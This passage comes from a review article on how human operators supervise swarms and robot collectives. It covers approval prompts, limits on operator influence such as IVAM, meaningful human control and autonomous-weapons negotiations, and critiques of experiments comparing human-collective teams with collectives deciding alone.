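|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

The averages were in the expected direction, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Hamdan and colleagues say the pandemic cut the study short, leaving it too small to detect modest effects. The study therefore can't show that people ignore the loss of robots.

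Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) studied the problem again in an online experiment, reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. When the researchers controlled for the number of targets found, people were less willing to rely on swarms that had lost more robots. Together, the two studies suggest that losses reduce stated trust, though perhaps not by much.

Stated trust may also be a poor guide to what people do. In the 2021 experiment, people who rated a swarm as trustworthy also tended to say they would rely on it (correlation 0.35), but neither answer was related to how long they waited before stepping in. Waiting time is an ambiguous measure of reliance, though, because a person might change the heading quickly out of distrust or because the swarm was approaching an obstacle.

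Designers shouldn't rely on the operator to work out how losing robots affects reliability. If the reliability table has rows for different numbers of robots, the system can automatically switch to a stricter prompt when the count falls and show the operator why. For example, a collective that normally announces its choice and allows time for a veto might ask for approval after losing a third of its robots.

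### Letting the operator ask for a better look

Approval prompts usually offer two answers, but an operator who is unsure may want more evidence before giving either. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) tested the option to get more evidence with 120 people who used a simulated swarm of drones to look for casualties. The drones sent back low-resolution images, and the participants judged whether each showed a casualty or a decoy, such as a tree or an animal. One group had only these images, while the other could also send a drone to take a sharper one but had to wait for it. Everyone completed two eight-minute missions, one with 8 images and one with 12.

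| | Low-resolution images only | Option of a sharper image |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties dismissed as decoys | 83 | 49 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |

The second group asked for a sharper image in 47% of cases. They were right 88% of the time when they asked and 86% of the time when they didn't, compared with 73% for the group that had no choice. People may have asked for help mainly with the difficult images and answered the easy ones straight away, as a designer would want. They may also have become more careful overall because they knew that better evidence was available.

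Abioye and colleagues rate the two groups' overall performance as similar, because the gain in accuracy came with a loss of speed. That judgement depends on their scoring, which gave speed twice the weight of accuracy. In a search where a dismissed casualty may die, avoiding 34 such mistakes could easily matter more than classifying 64 more images. The researchers note that speed may be preferable when rescue teams are plentiful, and accuracy when they are scarce.

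In a best-of-n decision, another round of assessment would be the equivalent of a sharper image. A third button on the approval prompt could send ten more robots to the leading site and delay the commitment until they report. The delay would last about as long as one round trip to the site, and the extra reports would reduce random errors in the site's estimated value.

### Prompts that change during a mission

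A system could also change its prompts as its performance changes. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, built such a system for a simulated swarm of 32 robots that searched for 100 hidden targets. Either the operator or a search algorithm chose the swarm's heading. If the swarm found three targets or fewer in 15 seconds, the screen showed an alert and left the choice of what to do to the operator. If the low performance continued for ten seconds, the system recommended handing control to the other party and started a ten-second countdown, during which the operator could veto the switch. When the countdown ended, the system made the switch itself and reported it to the operator, who could reverse it immediately.

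Twenty people used this mixed arrangement as well as full manual control and full autonomy. They found an average of 74.3 targets with manual control, 66.4 with the mixed arrangement and 55.6 with full autonomy, where the algorithm chose every heading. Full autonomy gave people much less work than the other two arrangements, but the mixed arrangement did not noticeably reduce their workload below that of manual control.

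The switching rule may explain part of the mixed result. It responded to a low rate of finds, whether or not the other party was likely to do better. When an operator reached an area with few targets, the system could recommend handing over to an algorithm that found fewer targets on average. A rule based on reliability would have compared the two first and, in this environment, would probably have left most headings to the operator.

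Nam and colleagues did not include a version with fixed prompts, so they couldn't test whether changing the prompts helped. None of the other experiments described here compared fixed prompts with prompts that change with measured reliability. The four-prompt scheme is therefore an inference from studies of how people rely on automation, and a designer should test it before depending on it.

Some researchers adapt the system to the operator instead. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) models a person's trust and workload to vary how much information a decision aid shows. It used online missions to fit the models. In each mission, a single robot reported whether a building contained gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. At the lowest level of transparency, people saw only the report and the recommendation. At the highest, they also saw seven thermal images from inside the building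 and could judge for themselves.

An undated University of Southampton project plans to adjust a swarm's autonomy according to the operator's brain activity. It would look for the signals that occur when a person notices undesirable behaviour, then give the swarm more autonomy when trust is high and let the operator take over when trust is low.

Trust seems a risky basis for this adjustment. Nam and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's trust ratings and the swarm's performance in the mixed and manual conditions, and a correlation of only 0.14 under full autonomy. Hussein and colleagues found that people who work with a reliable swarm let more of its errors through. If high trust also removed the prompts, the system would reduce supervision just when people had become less likely to catch an error. Trust measurements might be more useful combined with reliability measurements.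 For example, the system could show more evidence when an operator trusts it more than its record justifies.

A second University of Southampton project aims to have the system assess how critical a situation is and then decide what to display, how and when. The system would then take into account the stakes as well as the chance of error, so even a reliable collective could ask for approval before a dangerous move.

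To adjust what it asks the operator during a mission, the system needs a current estimate of its own reliability. Agreement among the robots is a poor guide, because a collective that strongly favours nearby sites may agree on the wrong one. The reliability table is a better source if it has rows for situations the operator can see. Another possible source is predictions made during the mission by formal models, which engineers normally use to check a design in advance. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025) studied this approach with 180 participants in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*.

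The collective's record in the current mission is too short to replace these estimates. If eight of its first ten choices were right, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, which could justify almost anything from asking the operator to decide to reporting the choice afterwards. The operator also may not learn which choices were right if the robots never discovered the best site. It would be safer to start with the prompt that the simulations support, involve the operator more as soon as there is a clear failure or a loss of robots, and involve the operator less only after many good decisions.

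## Limiting how far one operator can push the collective

Even a well-chosen prompt may reach an operator who is tired, misinformed or busy with another collective. If that person can force any choice, one mistake can override the measurements of a hundred robots. A designer can lower this risk by limiting operator influence, which is how far the operator's input can change what the robots do. However, this limit also makes it harder for an operator who is right to correct the robots.

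### The trade-off between influence and fault tolerance

In 2017, Crandall and colleagues proposed that the more influence an operator has over a hub-based collective, the fewer faults the collective can tolerate. They sketched three possible trade-off curves. In the best case, fault tolerance stays nearly level as influence rises from low to moderate, then drops. In a less favourable case, fault tolerance falls as much as influence rises. In the worst case, even a little influence eliminates most fault tolerance. These curves are hypothetical, and the researchers expected the real shape to depend on the robots' rules and the type of control.

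They also suggested that a collective is more likely to strike a good trade-off if it keeps five properties that Millonas listed in 1993. It should be able to make simple calculations about space and time, respond to quality, avoid putting all its resources into too narrow a channel, avoid reacting to every fluctuation, and still change its behaviour when the change is worthwhile. A beacon that attracts every explorer to one spot would put too many resources into one channel, and a collective that obeys each new order at once would react to every fluctuation.

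Two years later, Ashcraft and colleagues described the same idea in terms of performance, which they expected to rise with influence at first and then fall. In the master's thesis behind that work, *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Ashcraft (2019) suggests that at some middle level, or interval, of influence, the robots benefit from useful input without suffering much from harmful input. The researchers had no unit for influence and could say only that one control gives more of it than another, so a designer can't calculate the best level in advance.

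A small calculation shows what a middle level needs in order to be the best one. Let r be the collective's reliability and h the chance that the operator favours the best site. Suppose a limiter lets the operator's preference decide the outcome a share w of the time, whether the preference is right or wrong. Accuracy is then

(1 − w)r + wh

This is linear in w, so no middle setting is better than both extremes. Full influence is best if the operator is right more often than the collective, and no influence is best if less often.

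A middle level of operator influence can beat both extremes only if wrong input has less effect than right input. Suppose r is 0.5 and h is 0.6, so accuracy is 0.50 with no influence and 0.60 with full influence. Now suppose that with a weak beacon, a right hint corrects 60% of the choices that would have been wrong, while a wrong hint spoils only 20% of the choices that would have been right, because the robots assess the sites themselves. Accuracy rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. A good limiter therefore holds back wrong input more than right input, and the total amount it holds back is a poor measure of how well it works.

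### Devices that limit influence

Designers can limit an operator's influence by making beacons expire, letting robots ignore them and requiring the operator to wait between placements. Ashcraft and colleagues later added a cap on how many robots respond. Each of these limits suits a different kind of failure.

| Device | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input expires | An operator who is distracted or loses contact | An operator who keeps renewing a bad input |
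| Robots ignore some inputs | A single bad input | The same input repeated many times |
| Waiting period between inputs | Rapid, repeated commands | It also delays an operator who wants to correct a mistake |
| Cap on responding robots | Losing many robots to one instruction | The operator may be too weak to end a deadlock |

Crandall and colleagues expected each robot's chance of ignoring a beacon to hinder erring or malicious users, because some robots would go on exploring and might find a better site. This protection weakens quickly if the operator keeps placing beacons. At the 20% rate in the later user study, if 100 robots each came within range of every beacon and made a fresh choice each time, about 20 would ignore one beacon, 4 would ignore two in a row, and fewer than 1 would ignore three in a row. A waiting period between beacons helps. If the wait after each beacon expires is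 as long as the beacon lasted, the operator can keep a beacon active for at most half the time.

A designer can also address the cause of bad input without reducing the operator's influence. Crandall and colleagues planned for the hub to predict when each explorer should return, and to warn the operator if robots that left in a certain direction kept disappearing.

Better decision rules may also reduce the need for limits. Cody and colleagues reported that with their bias-reducing model, M2, the team's success was resilient to changes in the operator's actions, which they counted as fault tolerance. But their volunteers had no false reports to act on, so the experiment can't show how M2 would withstand a determined operator who is wrong.

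### What a stubborn operator can do

Ashcraft and colleagues simulated such an operator in 2019, with four sites at equal distances from the hub. The operator received possibly false information about the sites' quality from an outside source, and placed beacons on the supposedly best site for the whole run, whatever the robots reported.

The operator could make the collective choose any site, regardless of its quality, with the strong beacon, Attractor 1. With the weak beacon, Attractor 0, the collective chose the best site more often, even when the operator pushed it towards a worse one.

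In another environment, traps surrounded the best site and destroyed any robot that entered them. The simulated operator knew about the site but not the traps, and kept attracting robots there. The collective lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one, which could leave too few to reach a decision.

These simulations show how much damage each beacon allows, but the operator in them is an extreme case. A person who saw most of the robots vanish would probably stop sending more.

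### How IVAM adjusts the limit

A fixed limit has to suit both good and bad input. Ashcraft and colleagues built the Influence Verification and Adjustment Module (IVAM) to vary the limit in response to feedback from the robots and the operator. IVAM controls how many robots the strong beacon can call out of the hub.

1. The operator places a beacon in some direction from the hub.
2. IVAM sets a quota of one to five robots for that direction, depending on how far the beacon is from the hub.
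3. Once that many have left, IVAM stops the beacon from calling out any more.
4. IVAM monitors the robots that enter the hub. When those sent in that direction return, it allows others to go.

If traps destroy the first group, no robots return and IVAM sends no replacements. A collective of 100 robots should therefore lose no more than about 5% of its members from the hub to a mistaken beacon, plus any explorers that wander into range.

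The published rule depends on departures and returns, and does not compare the operator's preferred site with what the robots have reported. It therefore slows correct pushes as well as mistaken ones. The delay gives robots at the hub time to recruit for sites they have assessed themselves. In preliminary tests, IVAM limited the effect of poor input about as well as the weak beacon did, without reducing performance when the input was good.

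### Two simulated operators

Ashcraft and colleagues then compared three settings, all with the strong beacon. The operator could have up to eight beacons active at once in the high-influence setting and only one in the low-influence setting. The IVAM setting also allowed one beacon, but with the module switched on.

The operator's map could be perfect, incomplete or mislabelled. An incomplete map left out some sites, always including the best one. A mislabelled map showed every site in the right place but gave the wrong quality for most or all of them. The researchers designed three environments to make the best site hard for the robots to find. Without an operator, the collective chose it in 34% of 300 runs.

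Two programs acted as the operator before any people did. One, the stubborn program, always placed its beacons on the site that looked best on the original map. The other, the updating program, started the same way but switched to a better site if the robots reported one. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs, except those in the last column, which come from 90.

| Operator and setting | Perfect map | Missing sites | Mislabelled sites | All |
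|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn, high influence | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Stubborn, low influence | 100% | 0% | 3% | 34% |
| Stubborn, IVAM | 97% | 23% | 37% | 52% |
| Updating, high influence | 67% | 37% | 33% | 46% |
| Updating, low influence | 73% | 20% | 33% | 42% |
| Updating, IVAM | 93% | 37% | 60% | 63% |

IVAM did best with both programs. With the stubborn program, it also limited bad input far more than good. It kept nearly all the benefit of a perfect map, and when the map was wrong, it returned the collective's success rate to roughly what it was without an operator.

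With a perfect map, the updating program did worse than the stubborn one under high and low influence, even though it used more information. In all 18 of its failures under these conditions, the collective did not settle on any site before the time limit, possibly because the program kept moving its beacons as new reports arrived. With IVAM and a perfect map, the collective failed to settle in only one of 30 runs.

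### Thirty-six people

The result changed when people were in control. Ashcraft and colleagues recruited 36 participants, 30 of them students, and assigned 12 to each setting. Each participant completed three missions with 100 robots, one mission on each type of map, lasting about 16 minutes each. The figures are missions in which the collective chose the best site.

| Setting | Perfect map | Missing sites | Mislabelled sites | All |
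|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Low influence | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| IVAM | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |

IVAM went from best to worst. The oddest result is that people succeeded 11 out of 12 times with high influence and mislabelled sites, where the stubborn program never succeeded. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people with eight beacons were more inclined to explore and to check the map against what the robots found. Neither program did this, because both placed beacons only on the site they currently rated best. A mislabelled map still showed where every site was, so a suspicious person could send robots to several and compare the reports.

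IVAM made such checks slower, since only a few robots could leave in any direction. Participants with high influence also used it with some restraint, placing about 20 beacons a minute out of a possible 67, compared with about 5 with low influence and 6 with IVAM.

High influence did worst with a perfect map, where people had the least need to explore. Four of the six failures there came from collectives that never settled. Separating wrong choices from missing decisions shows how differently the settings failed. (The number of wrong choices is what remains after subtracting the other two columns from 36.)

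| Setting | Best site | Another site | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 25 | 4 | 7 |
| Low influence | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| IVAM | 18 | 12 | 6 |

When collectives under high influence reached a decision, they chose the best site in 25 of 29 cases (86%), compared with 63% under low influence and 60% under IVAM. The stubborn operator in the simulations forced bad choices, but the real people with the most influence rarely did. They more often prevented the robots from making any choice.

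Ashcraft and colleagues saw two main causes of this failure. Some operators kept placing beacons, on many sites or on a single one, which kept the robots from meeting the condition for commitment. In other missions, the robots split between two sites of similar quality, and the operator had too little influence to settle the choice. IVAM might help with excess beacons, but because it only reduces the operator's influence, it made the splits harder to resolve.

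The researchers suggested letting the human make the final choice. Participants seemed to spend most of each mission getting the robots to converge, and the researchers thought this change would save a lot of time with little effect on which site was chosen. No participant had that option, so the suggestion still needs to be tested.

### How far the numbers support a rule

Ashcraft and colleagues concluded from these results that low influence is better when the operator's information is good and high influence is better when it is poor. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* repeats this conclusion in its review of earlier work. The conclusion matches the averages, but there is too little evidence to base a design rule on it.

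Each cell contains only 12 missions, so 11 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 65% to 99%, and 6 successes with a rate of 25% to 75%. Each setting also had its own group of 12 people, so a few unusually able participants could have raised one group's results.

The overall analysis found no significant main effect of influence (p = 0.29). Differences this large between the three settings would be quite common even if the settings were equally good. Map quality did have an effect (p = 0.034), and so did its interaction with the influence setting (p = 0.024). The interaction gives some support to the idea that the best level of influence depends on the operator's information.

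The study doesn't identify the best level for each map. The researchers made 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine combinations, and eight had p-values below 0.05. About two would be expected by chance if there were no real differences. The researchers report no correction for multiple comparisons. None of the eight would pass the strict Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0014, because the smallest was 0.0107.

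Only one of the eight compares two settings with the same map. In that comparison, high influence did better than IVAM when sites were mislabelled (p = 0.029). The eight don't include the contrast between low and high influence with a perfect map (92% against 50%).

In the user study, "low influence" also meant fewer strong beacons. No participant used the weak beacon, which had done much less damage than the strong one in the trap simulation. The study is good evidence that a limiter tuned on simulated operators can fail with real ones, but weaker evidence about which limits people need.

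All three settings beat the 34% the collective achieved alone. The environments contained patterns that people but not the robots could recognise, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Why responsibility may require an override

Limits are meant to guard against operator error, but in a high-risk mission the operator may also be accountable for the outcome. If an operator orders the collective out of a threatened area, but a limiter keeps most of the robots there and the threat destroys them, it seems unfair to hold the operator responsible for a loss they tried to prevent.

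*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews this problem for drone swarms in disaster response. Longo adopts an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator without these can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to the system who takes the blame for failures that a much larger arrangement of people and machines produced.

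Many ethicists and lawyers call the remedy "meaningful human control". Longo describes two conditions for it, following Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, including changed instructions. The tracing condition requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be able to understand, what the system can do and their role in it.

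A limiter can break the tracking condition. In the threatened-base example, the threat can affect the robots' decision only through the operator's report. If the limiter weakens that report so much that the robots still choose the exposed site, the collective has failed to respond to the most important reason in the mission.

Unlimited influence doesn't guarantee meaningful control. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 articles and cite three components of such control from Horowitz and Scharre: people can make informed, conscious decisions, they have enough information about the consequences, and they are trained to control the system effectively. An operator with eight beacons and a false map can influence the collective but lacks the necessary information. Steane and colleagues found very little guidance on how to design for these components.

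Longo also points out that meaningful control does not require a person to direct every drone. People and institutions need to control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and morally significant classifications, and to be able to intervene where feasible. Each person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority. By this reasoning, an organisation may limit its operators, provided it accepts responsibility for what the limit prevents them from doing.

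Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, argue that human commanders must be able to override autonomous decisions when failure could cost lives. They favour a central command node, with a backup node and several communication paths in case of failure. Even with those safeguards, they rate the fault tolerance of central control as medium and that of decentralised control as high. These ratings are qualitative, and they count any three coordinated vehicles as a swarm, so their case applies less clearly to a large collective. A backup node also does not protect against a commander's mistake, because it will transmit the same bad order.

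*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. It notes that this is hard to achieve without limiting the system's autonomy, and proposes replacing the idea of control with that of command.

### The same dispute over weapons

Governments are negotiating over similar requirements for lethal autonomous weapons. The talks show which human powers people are least willing to give up, though they don't set rules for rescue or monitoring robots. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep draft provisions that would let only humans change a system's target and mission parameters and would require a way to deactivate or neutralise the system.

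Others object to requiring too much human control. In an undated UN transcript, one delegation argues that people can't intervene meaningfully throughout an air-defence system's operation when threats arrive within seconds. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 countries agreed to develop an instrument over two years but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

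Part of the disagreement is about timing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* includes a question put to states in 2025 about whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call this kind of supervision anticipatory, because the operator sets constraints before the system starts to decide. Unlike intervention during the mission, it remains possible when the collective is decentralised and the radio link is poor.

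### Possible arrangements

A designer can set different limits for different controls. The threatened-base example shows how several arrangements might work if the operator's report is true, and what the collective might lose if it is false.

| Arrangement | The threat is real | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted orders | The operator sends the robots to the sheltered site | The collective gives up a very good base at once |
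| The same limiter on every control | The robots may still move into danger | The robots can still choose the best site |
| Limited supplementation and an unrestricted stop | The operator blocks the move, then uses hints to build support elsewhere | The mission loses time, but the best site stays available |
| Limits that a second person can lift | The order works if the second person answers in time | The second person may notice the mistake |
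| Boundaries set before the search | The robots never consider the exposed site | The collective loses a good option, perhaps without anyone noticing |

None of the studies described here has compared these arrangements. Limited supplementation with an unrestricted stop seems the most promising for a mission with serious risks. Unlike a single limiter, it lets the operator always prevent a particular move, as responsibility seems to require, without making it easy to force the robots to a site that their own assessments count against.

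Unlike the investigate, abandon and decide requests, the stop command has to release robots that have already committed. It also has to specify what they do next. Freezing every robot in place could leave the whole collective in the path of the threat. A better version would prevent robots from committing and the hub from moving, but let robots keep exploring, assessing and recruiting.

An unrestricted stop can make the operator a single point of failure, because someone who keeps using it can prevent a decision indefinitely, much as some participants did with their beacons. If the stop expires after a few minutes, the collective may carry out the move that the operator forbade. If it never expires, a lost radio link leaves the robots waiting. As with approval and veto prompts, whether the stop should expire depends on which outcome would be worse. Giving a second operator the power to release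 the stop could help.

The collective may also need a way out of a deadlock. A designer could let the operator choose between two sites when both have substantial support and neither has gained any for some time. The operator would then have the final say in the situation where Ashcraft and colleagues found IVAM too restrictive, but the robots' assessments would still determine which sites the operator could choose from.

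Two other studies suggest changing the degree of control during a mission. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* recommends abstract control, with finer control available when a flock splits or scatters. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (2024) describes a hierarchy under a "brain" robot that the swarm can select dynamically, and reports that designers can balance performance against communication. Neither studied a limiter on a best-of-n decision, but a collective could similarly keep its limits on most of the time and relax them for a defined emergency.

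Operators need to know when the system is limiting their input. Longo recommends that they be able to understand and contest any change in a system's autonomy. With a limiter such as IVAM, the display could show "5 robots sent, waiting for their return" beside the beacon, so the operator doesn't mistake the weak response for a lost command.

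## Testing whether the human-collective team does better

Giving an operator influence over a collective doesn't guarantee better decisions, so an evaluator has to compare the team with simpler arrangements. A fair test runs the same missions in three versions:

- The collective decides alone, without commands from anyone.
- The operator and the collective share the decisions.
- The operator makes every choice, and the robots only search, report and carry out orders.

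Testing a human-collective team requires two comparisons: one with the collective alone, to show whether the operator helps, and one with an operator who makes every choice, to show whether the robots' own deliberation helps. The experiment by Cody and colleagues included all three versions. The team was right about 88% of the time, which was better than the collective alone (about 75%) but worse than the operator making every choice (about 93%).

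The versions being compared should use the same robots, sites, controls and display. Participants should also try the versions in different orders, because people improve with practice and get tired.

### What to measure

The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) separates effectiveness (whether the team achieves its mission) from efficiency (how much time and other resources it uses). An evaluator also needs to know what the work demands of the operator.

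| Measure | What it records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that end at the best site | Whether the choices are good |
| Time | From the start of a decision to arrival at the new site | Whether better choices cost a delay |
| Requests | Commands per decision or per minute | How much steering the result needed |
| Overrides | Orders to give up a site that already has support | How often the operator opposed the collective |
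| Awareness | Answers to questions asked during the mission | Whether the operator could follow events |
| Workload | Ratings or physical signals such as heart rate | Whether the operator could keep going |

Researchers often sort the questions that test an operator's awareness into three levels defined by the engineer Mica Endsley: what the operator perceives, what it means, and what will happen next. To measure workload, most use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well the person felt they did.

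### Twenty-eight operators and four collectives

Cody and colleagues recruited 28 people from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area. Each person supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones at once, in three trials of 20 minutes, with five minutes of practice before each. Each trial required 12 decisions. One half of the trial began with easy decisions and the other half with difficult ones, but the difficulty of later decisions depended on where each hub had moved.

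One trial used the original model, M1, and another used the bias-reducing model, M2. In the third, M3, the drones still explored and reported targets but did not recruit or inhibit one another, so the operator had to build support with investigate requests and then issue a decide request. Half the operators began with M1 and half with M2, and everyone used M3 last.

| | M1 team | M2 team | M3 (operator chooses) |
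|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 78.6% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Correct, difficult decisions | 56.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Mean time, all decisions | 3.01 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
| Mean time, easy decisions | 2.10 min | 3.37 min | 4.67 min |
| Mean time, difficult decisions | 4.22 min | 4.67 min | 6.24 min |

Operators improved both collectives. In difficult decisions, M1's accuracy rose from 6.8% alone to 56.3% with an operator, and M2's rose from 64.0% to 81.4%. M2 also finished about 50 seconds sooner with an operator than alone.

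M2 teams decided about a quarter faster than M3 operators, who made every choice themselves, but they were no more accurate. M3 had higher average accuracy in every category, although the differences were not statistically significant. For this task, the evidence in favour of sharing decisions is that it saves time and effort.

The time saving was largest for teams using M1 on easy decisions. They were right about as often as operators using M3 and took less than half as long. M1 is fast and usually right when the best target is close to the hub, so an operator could mostly let it proceed.

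Comparing results within each difficulty level is more reliable than comparing overall averages. Operators raised M2's accuracy by about 17 percentage points in difficult decisions and 18 in easy ones, but by only 14 overall. This suggests the unaided collectives faced a larger share of easy decisions, probably because their choices took them to different places.

### How the score can decide the winner

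An evaluator who wants to combine accuracy and time into one score has to decide how much weight to give each. Dividing average accuracy by average time gives a rough count of correct decisions per minute for each collective.

| Correct decisions per minute | Easy | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 alone | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| M1 team | **0.45** | 0.13 | **0.26** |
| M2 alone | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
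| M2 team | 0.28 | **0.17** | 0.22 |
| M3 (operator chooses) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The M1 teams win overall on this score, even though more than a fifth of their decisions were wrong. The score counts a wrong choice only as lost time, and it counts every minute saved as useful, as if another decision were always waiting.

Suppose instead that each wrong choice cancels out k correct ones. Using the overall averages, the M1 teams score highest when k is below about 0.9, the M2 teams when it is between 0.9 and 3, and M3 when it is above 3. An evaluator should therefore choose k before seeing the results. For a hub that might move into a threatened area, k could be very large, which would favour the operator who decides everything, if the operator is well informed and the radio link holds.

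### Requests, overrides, awareness and workload

| Average | M1 team | M2 team | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per decision per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Investigate requests per decision per minute | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Overrides per operator in 12 decisions | 4.79 | 2.21 | 5.00 |
| Correct answers about what was visible | 86.3% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Correct answers about what it meant | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
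| Correct predictions | 78.6% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Overall workload (out of 100) | 58.3 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Mental demand (out of 33.3) | 22.2 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Time demand (out of 33.3) | 11.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

The request rate understates how much more effort M3 took than M2, because M3's decisions also took longer. Multiplying the rate by the average decision time gives about 2.6 requests per decision with M2 and 7.1 with M3. If all four collectives were deliberating at once, an operator would have sent a request about every 23 seconds with M2 and every 11 seconds with M3. An operator who can keep up the faster pace might manage about eight M2 collectives, though that many could be too hard to follow, and nobody in this experiment supervised more than four.

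Accuracy depended on the operator much more with M1 than with M2. In difficult decisions, more requests were associated with more correct choices with M1 (correlation 0.58), but M2 showed no such relationship. Cody and colleagues infer that M2 tolerates differences between operators. That is plausible, but such a correlation can mislead in either direction, because people send more requests when a decision seems to be going wrong.

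The override counts seem safer to use for comparing M1 with M2 than as the number of times people stepped in. M3 never formed a choice of its own, so its five "overrides" were mostly operators abandoning targets they had promoted themselves. The counts also don't fit the other published figures. Every override is an abandon request, and operators using M1 averaged 0.02 abandon requests per decision per minute. Over 12 decisions of about three minutes each, that is fewer than one request per operator, compared with 4.79 overrides. Either the researchers counted the two differently or one figure is wrong.

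The models differed significantly on only one type of awareness question, prediction. Operators predicted M2's behaviour best. M1 may have changed too quickly for them, and with M3 they may have been too busy issuing requests. Each operator answered only three prediction questions per model, so one lucky guess raised their score by 33 percentage points.

People sent the most requests with M3 but reported the lowest mental and time demands, though overall workload scores did not differ significantly. With M1 and M2, operators had to work out what the robots were about to do and act before the robots committed.

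### Checking the published claims

Cody and colleagues write that human influence made M1's success rate in difficult decisions more than ten times higher. Their averages, 56.25% with operators and 6.8% without, give a factor of about eight. They also conclude that operators reduced decision times for both models. This is true of M2, but M1 teams took longer than M1 alone (3.01 minutes compared with 2.46). The delay was probably worthwhile, since it came from difficult decisions, which M1 alone almost always got wrong.

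A more serious problem is that M3 always came last. People had already spent 40 minutes supervising collectives with the same display and requests before they reached it. Cody and colleagues expected M3 to benefit from this practice, which may have raised its accuracy and lowered its workload ratings. Without the practice, M2 teams might have matched or beaten it. The speed result is more secure, because M3 was slowest even with the most practised operators. Tiredness could also have worked against M3, so only a test with all six possible orders would settle the question.

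Many of the statistical tests also treat the 12 decisions that one person made in a trial as if 12 different people had made them. A skilled operator tends to be right repeatedly, so 336 decisions by 28 people contain less information than 336 decisions by 336 people. The 25-percentage-point gap between M1 and M2 teams in difficult decisions is large enough to remain convincing despite this problem, but the overall gap, with a reported p-value of 0.04, is less certain.

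The comparison with the unaided collectives is also flawed because it applied a rank-based test to two different kinds of score. The researchers averaged each unaided decision over ten simulated runs, which gave scores such as 70% or 90%, but scored each team decision as either 0% or 100%. A single correct decision by a team therefore ranked above a collective that had been right nine times out of ten. Even if a team and a collective were both right 90% of the time, the team would tend to rank higher. The p-values from these comparisons mean little, but the average improvements are so large that operators almost certainly helped.

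M3 may be more accurate than M2, even though the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Even if all the decisions are treated as independent, the difference could plausibly be from about zero to nine percentage points in M3's favour. An experiment would need roughly 660 independent decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the observed one (88.4% for M2 against 92.9% for M3). That is 55 people making 12 decisions each, or more people if each person's decisions tend to be similar. Comparing each person's results across versions could reduce the number needed.

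The operators' rankings of the three models after the experiment look like the result of a recording error. According to the published averages, all 28 operators put M3 last for responsiveness, second for performance and first for ease of understanding, and they split exactly 14 to 14 over M1 and M2 on each question. Such complete agreement is very unlikely. Half of the operators used M1 first, half used M2 first, and everyone used M3 third. The averages would come out exactly like this if, on each question, a model's rank depended only on whether the operator used it first, second or third. The rankings are best left out of any argument about which model people preferred.

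### A player with other things to do

Cody's operators only had to supervise. In 2023, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues gave people a second task in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*. Each participant collected treasure in a virtual city while trying to avoid three pursuers. Three drones detected people and marked them on a small map, but could not tell pursuers from harmless pedestrians. A player began with five lives and scored one point for each treasure and three for each life left after five minutes.

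The participants played without drones and with four kinds of control:

- With waypoint control, they traced a separate route for each drone.
- With user coverage, they shaded areas on a tablet, and the drones divided the search among themselves.
- With autonomous coverage, the drones chose where to search, concentrating on the player's blind spots and on people they had already seen.
- With shared coverage, the system added the player's shading to the drones' own priorities and gave both equal weight.

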